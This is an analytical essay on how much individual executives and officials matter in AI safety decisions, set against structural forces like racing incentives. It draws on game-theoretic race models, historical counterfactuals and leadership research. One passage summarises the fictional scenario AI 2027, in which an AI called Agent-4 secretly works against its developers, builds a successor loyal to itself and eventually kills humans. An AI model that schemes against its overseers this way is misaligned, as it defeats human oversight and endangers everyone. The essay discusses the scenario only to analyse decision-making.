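# How much individual decision-makers matter in AI safety decisions at companies and governments

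## Individuals and structures as rival explanations

AI companies and governments regularly make decisions that affect how safe AI systems are. A company that has finished training a new model can release it, delay it for further tests, or use it only internally. A government can permit or forbid the sale of advanced chips to another country, and it can pass or block a law on AI developers. A person or small group, such as a chief executive, a board of directors or a president, makes each of these choices. Advising chief executives and caring who sits on boards is worthwhile if the person in charge makes a large difference. But if anyone in the post would do much the same, it is better to focus on laws, treaties and the terms of competition.

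A company might release a finished model a week after its testers report worrying behaviour in it. One explanation is that rivals were about to launch, investors expected revenue and no law required a delay, so any chief executive would have released it. This is a structural explanation, which explains an outcome by incentives, resources, rules and competition, regardless of who holds the posts. Another explanation is that this particular chief executive was impatient and disbelieved the testers, and that a colleague with the same information would have waited. This explanation treats the outcome as contingent, meaning that it would have been different if some small earlier event or choice had been different. Both explanations rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different, which nobody can test by repeating the week.

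### A race model with interchangeable leaders

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express the structural explanation as a small mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They assume that the first such AI is transformative, so only the winner's precautions count.

Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

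Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the best team wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero with full safety.

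For example, suppose team A has capability 0.9, team B has capability 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The capability gap is 0.3, so A chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A's score is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which B can beat only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. Winning that way is worth just under 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so B has no reason to undercut A. If A had chosen 0.8 instead, B could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth about 0.5 to B, compared with 0.4 from letting A win. B would therefore cut its safety, A would respond by cutting its own, and both would keep cutting until A reached 0.6.

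The danger rises quickly with enmity. For the same two teams at e = 1, A's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%, while at e = 0.3 or below A can take every precaution. Adding teams also raises the danger. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of about 42% for two teams and about 67% for five. More surprisingly, sharing information can increase the risk. Two teams with enmity 1 that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 67% when all capabilities are public.

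The model treats all team leaders alike. The teams have the same level of enmity, agree on how good success would be and how bad disaster would be, and know the exact risk they are running. Each chooses the best response to the others' choices. Replacing the leader of team A would therefore leave the safety level at 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues assume this sameness without trying to establish it, so the model shows what follows if leaders are interchangeable but is not evidence that real leaders are.

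In the same equations, a particular person could most obviously matter through enmity. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that teams could have different levels of it. In the two-team case, B's enmity then determines A's safety level, because A has to guard against B's temptation to undercut. If a new chief executive at B resented A enough to raise B's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%, even though B loses the race either way. Enmity in this model is the loss from a rival's success as a share of the loss from a disaster, so a chief executive who dreads disaster more has lower enmity without liking the rival any better.

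A leader's character could also directly affect the choice of safety level. Suppose the head of A fixes a level and refuses to change it, while B still calculates its level as before, with enmity 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but the result follows from their definitions.

| Safety level fixed by the head of A | B's best reply | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
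| 0.4 | does not undercut | A | 60% |
| 0.6 (the equilibrium) | does not undercut | A | 40% |
| 0.8 | cuts to just under 0.5 | B | about 50% |
| 0.9 | cuts to just under 0.6 | B | about 40% |
| 1.0 | cuts to just under 0.7 | B | about 30% |

A reckless head of A adds 20 points of risk and gains nothing, since A was already winning. A moderately cautious one also raises the risk, because B overtakes A and wins with fewer precautions than A would have taken at equilibrium. Only a head who insists on nearly every precaution lowers the risk, and A then loses the race. So even in a model built to show the force of competition, the head of the leading team can change the chance of disaster a good deal by departing from the best response. Whether real chief executives ever do so is an empirical question. They also differ in how large they think the danger is, which the model leaves out.

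### The structural view of AI risk

Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, then a professor at Oxford, stated the structural position less formally in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one person, the malicious user or the careless engineer, who could have prevented it by behaving better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if that person behaved differently. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

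The outbreak of the First World War is a historical example of a structural explanation. In a prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. In this account, the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they left leaders with less time and fewer choices.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example from AI is the death of a pedestrian struck by one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking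 of closing the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the crash as a lesson about incentives, and for the engineers it was one. But part of the incentive came from the views of one newly appointed executive, so what employees experience as structure can be the decision of someone above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not ask whether another executive would have left the unit alone.

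People inside the AI companies have come to describe their position in structural terms. Experts told Fortune (2026) in July that no single company could credibly slow down alone, since it would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. In the same week, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting although both would be better off if both held back. In the same article, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called for coordination to slow the race. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements are good evidence of how the situation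 looks from inside, but weaker evidence that the companies had no choice, because anyone who has decided to press on has a motive to describe the decision as forced.

Before working on AI, Dafoe studied technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society whatever people want. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this idea. When they examine how the bicycle or the aeroplane came about, they find people with competing visions, dead ends and choices that could have gone otherwise. Dafoe argues that both sides can be right within limits, which depend mainly on the scale of analysis. Choices are visible and often open over months inside one organisation, but over decades and across whole societies, trends appear that hardly respond to anyone's choices. Speaking in February 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice,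 Dafoe cited as examples the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of the Second World War, and the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition drives these trends. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage by adopting it, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Competition cannot select against a choice that gives rivals no advantage, and it takes time to work even when the advantage is real. A chief executive who delays a model by three months may therefore determine what happens in those months, even if the delay doesn't show on a thirty-year chart of AI capabilities.

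In the same interview, Dafoe said that in pivotal moments much depends on "the very character of key individuals". Dafoe gave this as a reason for moving from an academic centre to Google DeepMind to advise its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, whose safety-mindedness and wisdom Dafoe praised. The two positions are compatible if pivotal moments are short and rare. Still, Dafoe presented the claim about character as a general lesson from history, without testing it, while explaining a career based on it.

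### A scenario that turns on one vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario published in April 2025, gives the clearest picture of such a moment in writing about AI. It describes in detail how AI more capable than any human might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the decisions of companies and governments.

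In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field by two months over a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain's most advanced system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. In September 2027, the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. An insider leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and after a public outcry the American government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would add safety training and monitoring but let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

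*AI 2027* then offers the reader two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. Quick fixes fail, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and builds more transparent systems. Humans survive, and the committee holds enormous power. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two of them need to change sides to produce the other outcome.

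The two endings of AI 2027 are limited evidence that individuals matter, because its authors chose to write both. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and added the other because they wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They explain the vote to slow down by public pressure and the committee members' own fears of misalignment (an AI having goals other than those its makers intended), but both were also present in the race ending. They don't say who cast the deciding votes or what in those people's characters tipped them. The scenario depicts an outcome that could easily have gone the other way, but it leaves open whether different members would have voted differently.

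Structural pressures also drive much of the plot before the vote. *AI 2027*'s own summary notes that the people who get to decide stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down, and that China's closeness in the race pressures the United States to press on. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, increases that pressure by putting two strong competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. The group chose this setup because it saw several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In the race model, a smaller gap leaves the leading team less room for precautions. In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, spoke in favor of a plan to avoid such a future. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan recommends an international deal among the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States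 and China. This remedy does not depend on finding wiser committee members.

### Greenstein's two tests

The phrase "this person mattered" combines two claims, which the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). He was answering colleagues who doubted that politicians' personalities belonged in serious explanations of politics. Greenstein distinguished action dispensability, which is whether the outcome would have been the same without this person's action, from actor dispensability, which is whether another person in the same position would have acted the same way. He added in a note that, strictly speaking, the second term refers to the actor's personal characteristics rather than the actor.

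Suppose the head of a village school closes it on a snowy day. If the buses had stopped running and no pupil could have come, the action was dispensable, because the classrooms would have been empty anyway. If the buses were running, the action mattered because it emptied the classrooms. But if the county required every head to close when the forecast passed a certain threshold, it didn't matter who the head was, since anyone in the post would have closed the school. The head personally made the difference only if the buses were running, no rule forced the closure, and someone else in the post would have kept the school open.

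The useful comparison for a decision-maker is with a plausible replacement, the person or kind of person who would probably have held the post otherwise. For a head teacher, that might be the deputy who came second when the school last appointed a head. Comparing a head with the boldest one imaginable is less useful, because almost any head would look timid. Greenstein similarly suggested imagining how the other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. For a company, the plausible replacements are usually the executives whom its board would have considered, and for a government, the rival candidate or the next minister in line.

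Decisions also differ in persistence, which is how long their effects last before other forces undo them or would have produced them anyway. A pupil who misses a day of lessons may catch up by the end of the month, but missing the only sitting of a scholarship examination could affect the pupil for years. Neither of Greenstein's tests covers persistence, and for AI it may be the most important thing to know, because a rival can often release next month what one company withholds today.

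Under both tests, the circumstances matter as much as the person. A writer for Good Authority, a political science site, concludes from Greenstein's work that leaders are interchangeable in routine decisions and also when, in Robert Jervis's phrase, the "room is on fire" and everyone can see they should run. Character matters most between these extremes, when the danger is serious and the evidence ambiguous. The committee in *AI 2027* is in that position. Greenstein also held that individuals have more effect in environments that allow restructuring, but he warned that it is circular to prove a situation was open to change merely by pointing out that somebody changed it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how evenly the people involved were divided beforehand.

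The two tests also clarify the race model. Team A's choice of safety level determines the chance of disaster, so the action is indispensable, but the head of Team A is entirely dispensable because, by assumption, anyone in that position would choose 0.6. People who argue about whether leaders matter in AI often talk past each other because one side shows that a decision had large consequences and the other shows that anyone would have made it.

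For a real decision, then, a claim that one person made the difference comes down to five questions:

1. Who had the authority to decide? A chief executive whom a board, an investor or a government department can overrule may be announcing a choice that somebody else made.
2. What other choices were open? An option counts only if the person had the means to take it and could have kept the post for long enough to carry it out.
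3. Would another plausible holder of the post have chosen differently? This is the test of actor dispensability, with the plausible replacement as the standard of comparison.
4. Would a different choice have changed the outcome? This is the test of action dispensability. Like the question about the replacement, it calls for a counterfactual, and historians and political scientists have rules for telling careful ones from idle ones.
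5. How long did the effect last? Statisticians can estimate how much results vary with who is in charge across hundreds of leaders, but the persistence of a single decision has to be traced in the events that came after it.

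## How historians and political scientists argue that one person made the difference

*Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) begins its defence of the study of individuals with the Seven Years' War. In January 1762 Prussia was close to losing. Austria, France and Russia had worn down Frederick the Great's army and intended to carve up his kingdom. Then Empress Elizabeth of Russia, who detested Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised Frederick, made peace and ordered the Russian armies home. Peter's wife Catherine soon deposed him, but the coalition never regained its advantage and Prussia survived. The argument that Elizabeth and Peter made the difference depends on careful reasoning about what would have happened if Elizabeth had lived, because this can't be tested.

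### Two meanings of contingency

People who call such an event contingent may mean either of two things. The philosopher of biology John Beatty distinguished them in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), an article about Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether evolution would produce the same animals if it ran again. One meaning is that the outcome is unpredictable, because the same starting point can lead to different ends. The other is that the outcome depends on a particular earlier state, so a different start would have led to a different end. Beatty gives the example of a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which lacks this dependence because it could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats such dependence as a matter of degree. The more starting points lead to the same outcome, the closer that outcome is to being necessary.

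Whether an outcome was predictable is a separate question from whether it depended on one person. Suppose a company's board draws lots between two candidates for chief executive, both of whom would release the company's new model on the same day. Nobody can predict the winner, but the release date doesn't depend on the draw. Now suppose the board promotes an executive who has promised for years to hold back any model that fails a safety test. When a model fails and the executive holds it back, nobody is surprised, but the delay may depend entirely on that promotion. A claim that one person made the difference is about dependence, so showing that nobody saw the decision coming doesn't support it.

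According to Byman and Pollack, Prussia's survival required Empress Elizabeth of Russia to die in time, and nobody in 1761 could have known that she would. Her death was not enough by itself, because her successor, Peter III, also had to admire Frederick the Great.

Biologists can sometimes replay events, which historians can't do. In a later essay, Beatty describes an experiment in which Richard Lenski's team has kept twelve initially identical populations of bacteria in identical conditions. Their food contained citrate, which this species could not use. By about 31,500 generations, one population had evolved the ability to use it. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed that population's ancestors and let them evolve again. The ability appeared repeatedly, which suggested that a series of earlier accidents had already prepared this population for it. At the start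 of the experiment, nobody could have said which population would succeed, if any did, but from a later point success was fairly likely. Historical events can be like this too, and people who disagree about whether an event was contingent are often disagreeing about the date from which to replay it.

### Rules for a careful counterfactual

Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that when experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to test a claim about a cause. An analyst can imagine the cause absent and ask what would have followed, or look for similar real cases in which it was absent. A single case proves nothing by itself. Statisticians calculate degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory factors, minus one. One decision with one suspected cause gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the analyst has to add cases.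 These can be real or imagined, but for a decision with no close parallel, they usually have to be imagined.

Many historians have refused to use counterfactuals because they see their job as dealing with what happened. But structural explanations need counterfactuals too. Fearon quotes Kenneth Waltz, the best-known structural theorist of international relations, who held that the United States and the Soviet Union would have far surpassed every other country in military strength even if nobody had split the atom. Similarly, explaining Soviet foreign policy by Russia's position in the world implies that any government in Moscow would have made much the same choices. An executive who says that competition forced a release is also claiming that other executives would have done the same, and this needs as much support as the claim that they would have acted differently.

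The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin collected the rules for such counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The analyst should say exactly what is different and what would follow, and change as little of the known record as possible. The rest of the imagined world has to be compatible with that change. The steps from the change to the outcome should fit well-supported generalizations about how people and institutions behave, and the argument should, if possible, imply something that can be checked.

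Mikhail Gorbachev's part in ending the Cold War is a good case for applying these rules. The counterfactual needs to name a specific alternative leader. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, suggests looking at the people who might actually have succeeded Konstantin Chernenko in 1985, such as Viktor Grishin, Grigory Romanov and Yegor Ligachev. Their careers and past commitments, together with the state of the country that year, give some basis for inferring what each would have done. Putting Grishin in office and also filling the leadership with reformers would break the rules, because reformers would have been unlikely to pick him. George Breslauer and Lebow considered combinations of possible Soviet and American leaders and concluded that different choices could have sped up, slowed down, altered or derailed the settlement. Even here, later accidents limit what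 anyone can infer. In 1987 a young West German, Mathias Rust, landed a small aeroplane by Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove hard-line officers. A different leader might not have had that opportunity, or might not have used it.

Historians can check some counterfactuals against documents. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy administration officials argued that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had acted more firmly in earlier confrontations. If they were right, Soviet sources should show that Khrushchev doubted Kennedy's resolve. Lebow reports that the evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships.

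The rule of minimal change also helps historians choose where to begin. Beatty objects to thought experiments that rewind to some moment and alter it by a small miracle. It is better to go back to a moment when two things could really have happened. Dyson, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, gives two examples. A small number of different votes in 1960 would have put Richard Nixon in charge during the missile crisis, and a bullet a few inches off its path in 1963 would have left Kennedy to manage the war in Vietnam.

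Comparing a leader with a plausible replacement applies the same rule. In a talk on American presidents, Carnegie Council's *Presidential Leadership and the Creation of the American Era* (2013), Joseph Nye described keeping everything else the same and substituting the next most likely person to have been president. People can still disagree about the result. Many blame the Iraq War of 2003 on George W. Bush and the neoconservatives around him. *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a review of Frank Harvey's book on the subject, explains that if their preferences were necessary for the war, a victory for Al Gore in 2000 would have been sufficient for peace. According to Duck of Minerva's summary of the book (2013), Harvey argues that Gore would have gone to war too because the structural factors would have been the same. Both sides compare Bush with Gore, so their disagreement is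 about what Gore would have done, and only evidence about him, his likely advisers and the pressures on them could settle it.

### Long chains and hindsight

A counterfactual becomes less reliable with every step between the change and the outcome. Suppose someone argues that a different chief executive would have delayed a model, that the delay would have led rivals to wait, that the pause would have given a legislature time to pass a law, that other countries would have copied the law, and that those laws would have prevented an accident. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%, compared with 80% for the first alone. With ten such steps it is about 11%. Claims about a decision's immediate effects are therefore usually much safer than claims about its later ones.

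The 33% is the chance that events go exactly as the story describes. The accident might also have failed to happen for some other reason, so the chance of the final result can be higher. Structural accounts also have long causal chains. Lebow describes Mark Elvin's theory of the Chinese empire, in which an empire expands until the burden of its size cancels its technological lead. Heavy taxes then impoverish the peasants, revenue falls, the rulers hire barbarian soldiers, and the empire weakens or collapses. Elvin offered much evidence but, according to Lebow, never showed that Chinese leaders adopted these policies for the reasons his theory gives.

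Hindsight bias makes the steps that led to a known outcome seem more certain than they did beforehand. The historian Christopher Duffy remarked that if Empress Elizabeth of Russia had lived a few weeks longer, historians would by now have explained in convincing detail why Prussia's collapse was inevitable.

Tetlock and Lebow tested how easily such judgements shift. They asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically, these are the same moment, but Lebow reports that the experts saw substantially more contingency when asked about the violent outcomes. Imagining alternatives can correct for hindsight, but people who have just vividly pictured several disasters may also overrate how near they were. The experiment doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth.

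### The case for studying individuals

Waltz argued against explaining wars by the people who lead states. Human nature, he said, is the same in years of peace and years of war, so it can't explain why wars break out when they do. Byman and Pollack reply that the relevant fact is how much people differ. A few leaders are reckless, a few are extremely cautious, and most are in between, so a new leader can change a state's policy. Waltz also wanted theories to be simple, and he treated all states as seeking security first. Byman and Pollack answer that accuracy matters more than simplicity. They also argue that states content with their position behave differently from states that want more territory or prestige, and that leaders help decide which kind a state will be.

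Their most persuasive case is Adolf Hitler, because the evidence includes what his plausible replacements wanted. Most Germans in the 1930s wanted to overturn the peace terms of 1919, as did the army command and the other nationalist parties, but few were willing to fight another great war to do it. The senior generals opposed the attack on France in 1940 and opposed attacking Russia before Britain had made peace. Britain and France were ready to give up a great deal to avoid fighting. Another German leader could therefore have regained much of the lost territory without a general war. This evidence, much of it about what other people thought at the time, bears on both of Greenstein's tests.

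Byman and Pollack also compare Germany before and after 1890, when Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Otto von Bismarck. Bismarck had kept an alliance with Russia, restrained Austria and avoided frightening Britain. His successors ended the Russian alliance almost at once, and Wilhelm later built a fleet that drove Britain towards Germany's enemies. German society, trade and bureaucracy had hardly changed in those few years, which suggests that the change of leaders caused the change in policy. But German power was growing steadily, and Byman and Pollack concede that by the turn of the century even Bismarck might have struggled to prevent a hostile coalition.

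They acknowledge choosing "easy" cases, in which the individual's influence was obvious, because they wanted to generate hypotheses rather than test them. They also note that reckless leaders who never went to war may not be remembered as reckless, which would make the link between recklessness and war look stronger than it is. The cases therefore show that individuals can have enormous effects, but not how often they do.

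Three of their hypotheses are that individuals matter most when power is concentrated in one person's hands, when other pressures conflict or are ambiguous, and when circumstances are changing quickly. The Falklands War of 1982 is an example of conflicting pressures. After Argentina seized the islands, the Foreign Office advised the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, against sending a task force. Defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, the Treasury worried about the cost, and the United States wanted a diplomatic solution. Thatcher sent the task force anyway. With so many of her own officials urging restraint, another prime minister would plausibly have negotiated. Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, adds that individuals also matter more in decisions that involve trade-offs or symbolism, and notes that prime ministers also shape policy by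 choosing advisers and setting the agenda.

The hypothesis that individuals matter more when circumstances change fast is compatible with Robert Jervis's example of a burning room, where personality hardly matters because there is only one sensible response. In the Falklands crisis, experienced people recommended opposite courses, so urgency increased the influence of the person who had to choose.

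### Leaders who face different situations

Jervis was sceptical of the newer research on leaders, which he reviewed in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). The second question in the title is harder to answer, because leaders don't take office at random and no two of them face the same situation. A difference between their policies may therefore come from their circumstances rather than from the leaders themselves.

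In *Leaders at War* (2011), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argued that presidents intervene abroad in different ways because they hold different beliefs about where threats come from. John F. Kennedy thought that poverty and bad government made countries vulnerable to communism, and his interventions tried to reform them. Dwight Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson worried more about how other states behaved abroad. Saunders established each man's beliefs from what he said before becoming president, so that she wouldn't mistake the pressures of the office for his own convictions.

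In a roundtable on the book, Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues (2012) praised this research but questioned the comparison. By the spring of 1965, when Johnson was escalating the war, seven more North Vietnamese regiments had moved south and the South Vietnamese forces were weakening, so Johnson faced a choice that Kennedy never had. Paul MacDonald concluded that beliefs shaped the form of an intervention more than they determined whether one took place. Thomas Schwartz pointed out that the 1963 overthrow of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had changed conditions in the country and encouraged the North to step up its campaign. The coup took place under Kennedy, though he was ambivalent about it. If his administration helped bring it about, Kennedy's choices produced part of the situation that constrained Johnson.

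Kaarbo considers the debate over whether leaders matter unproductive and would rather study how they matter. That approach is reasonable for studying leadership in general, but it doesn't help with a particular decision, because another person in the post might well have made the same one.

### Leaders who bypass the usual selection

The way organisations choose leaders is one reason to expect those leaders to be interchangeable. Gautam Mukunda built a theory on this in *Indispensable* (2012). Like Nye, he compares each leader with the most likely alternative, in a passage quoted in LeadershipNow's *Do Leaders Really Matter?* (2012).

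In Mukunda's theory, a long career inside an institution works as a filter. Party elders, senior officers or directors watch candidates for years and pass over those whose views or temperament seem strange. The candidates who remain resemble one another, so it matters little which of them gets the post. Other leaders reach the top by inheritance, accident, sudden popularity or a very short career. Because nobody has screened them in this way, they vary more, and an institution that lets them in gets more of both the very best and the very worst leaders.

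Abraham Lincoln is one of Mukunda's main examples. Lincoln had served a single term in Congress before winning the presidency in 1860, while William Seward, the favourite for the Republican nomination, had been governor of New York and a senator. As secretary of state in the spring of 1861, Seward wanted to give up Fort Sumter, a federal fort in the seceding South, but Lincoln refused. Mukunda also compared historians' rankings of American presidents and found that unfiltered presidents appeared more often near the top and bottom.

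The rankings are weaker evidence than the comparison with Seward, because parties and voters may turn to outsiders when times are already abnormal. Abnormal times produce both triumphs and disasters whoever is in charge, and historians would hardly rank Lincoln so high if there had been no civil war. The theory also predicts only that outsiders' behaviour will vary more, not what a particular outsider will do. It does suggest that unusual decisions are more likely to come from a founder, who never had to rise through the company while others judged them, than from a successor promoted after twenty years there.

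### Critical junctures

Other scholars classify the moment instead of the leader. A critical juncture is a short period in which constraints are loose and choices have unusually lasting effects. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined the idea more strictly in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). They ask how much more likely than usual people's choices are to affect the outcome, and how long the effects last compared with the juncture itself. If a company's founders take six weeks to write a charter that governs it for twelve years, the effects last about a hundred times as long as the writing took.

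Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a critical juncture need not end in change. A government that nearly adopts a new constitution but keeps the old one has still gone through a critical juncture, provided the outcome could have been different. This avoids the circular reasoning that Greenstein warned against. The evidence has to show that people seriously considered other options and had the means to carry them out. Change may also be possible for one institution but not for another at the same moment. A boardroom crisis can put a company's whole leadership in question without changing anything about the market it sells to.

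Lucky timing can look like skill in a leader. In a book reviewed in Engelsberg Ideas' *Judging leadership is not a science*, Jared Diamond gives the example of Seretse Khama, who became Botswana's first president in 1966, a year before prospectors found diamonds there. Diamond argues that if Britain had stayed a year longer, it might have taken control of the diamonds, and Khama would have been a less successful president with the same abilities.

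### Sarajevo and the next spark

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria blamed Serbia and, with German backing, declared war on it a month later. Within days most of the great powers were fighting. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that the claim that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination is a standard example of a historical counterfactual.

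The killing nearly failed. Several conspirators had stationed themselves along the archduke's route that morning. One threw a bomb that missed, and others did nothing. Princip got his chance later, when the archduke's car took a wrong turning and stopped near him. A very small change to the record would keep Franz Ferdinand alive, so this counterfactual easily passes the test of minimal change.

Richard Ned Lebow argues that the First World War depended on the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. In his view, three developments with largely separate causes came together in 1914: Germany's fear of Russia's growing army, Austria's troubles in the Balkans, and Russia's determination not to back down again after earlier humiliations. The assassination gave Austria a pretext, but it also removed Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed war with Serbia. It outraged the German Kaiser, who had been his friend,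 and made it easier for leaders in Vienna and Berlin to accept risks they had previously declined. Without it, Lebow argues, Europe might have stayed at peace for a few more years, by which time Russia's rearmament could have made Germany's plan for a quick victory unworkable and German leaders more cautious.

William Thompson replied in *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003) that without Princip, some other crisis would probably have had the same effect, just as another streetcar will come along if you miss one. He pointed to the many rivalries among the European powers, which had grown more hostile and more entangled over the preceding decades, so that a quarrel between any two powers was increasingly likely to draw in the rest.

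Thompson's objection is an example of the general problem of redundant causes. If, for example, two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have, the first boy's throw broke the window but made no difference to whether it ended up broken. A backup cause like the second stone can make an action unnecessary even when everyone can trace how that action produced the result.

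Both scholars can draw on the same history. Europe had been through serious crises over Bosnia in 1908–09, Morocco in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912–13. None led to a general war, which supports Lebow's view that it took something unusual to start one, but crises kept coming, which supports Thompson's view. Suppose each new crisis had a 20% chance of starting a general war. Any one of them would probably have passed peacefully, but the chance of getting through five would have been about 33% (0.8⁵). If the danger had faded after two, the chance of peace would have been 64%. Nobody knows the true figures. Lebow and Thompson disagree mainly about how many more crises there would have been, and whether each would have been more or less dangerous than the last.

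Whether one person made the difference also depends on how the outcome is described. A general European war that began in 1916 would have been fought by different armies, and perhaps with different alliances and a different winner. Someone who asks only whether a general war would have come sooner or later may conclude that Princip hardly mattered, but the date made a great deal of difference to people who were of military age in 1914. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* similarly argues that the size and geography of the United States would probably have made it dominant in some form in the twentieth century anyway, but that its leaders strongly affected when that happened and what kind of dominance it was.

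## What has been measured about political leaders and chief executives

Byman and Pollack's histories don't show how often leaders make a difference. Economists and political scientists have studied this using data on hundreds of leaders at a time. They estimate the leader effect, the part of the variation in an outcome, such as economic growth or profit, that they statistically attribute to who was in charge.

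### Results help decide who stays in office

The American economy grew by more than 6% a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other post-war president. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, use this as an example of a record that could reflect either skill or good timing. Comparing results under successive leaders doesn't separate the two, because results also affect how long leaders keep their jobs.

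Suppose that luck alone decides whether a country grows by 0% or 4% in a given year, with equal chances, and that voters remove the government after every bad year. Each new leader then takes over after a year of 0% growth, and growth in the leader's first year averages 2%. Someone comparing growth before and after the change would wrongly conclude that new leaders raise it by an average of two percentage points.

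The pattern is milder in real countries. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimate that when growth falls by one percentage point, the chance of a change of leader that year rises by half a percentage point. Part of this link may arise because a change of leader can disrupt an economy. The link is much stronger in sport. Berry and Fowler find that American professional football teams replace their coach in 24% of years, and that this chance falls by 13 percentage points after a season with one standard deviation more wins. About two-thirds of figures typically fall within one standard deviation of their average.

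To get round the problem, researchers look for changes of leader that have nothing to do with results.

### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations because an economic or political crisis might provoke one. In 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 leaders died this way, most often of heart disease. Usable growth figures from both before and after the death were available for 57 of them.

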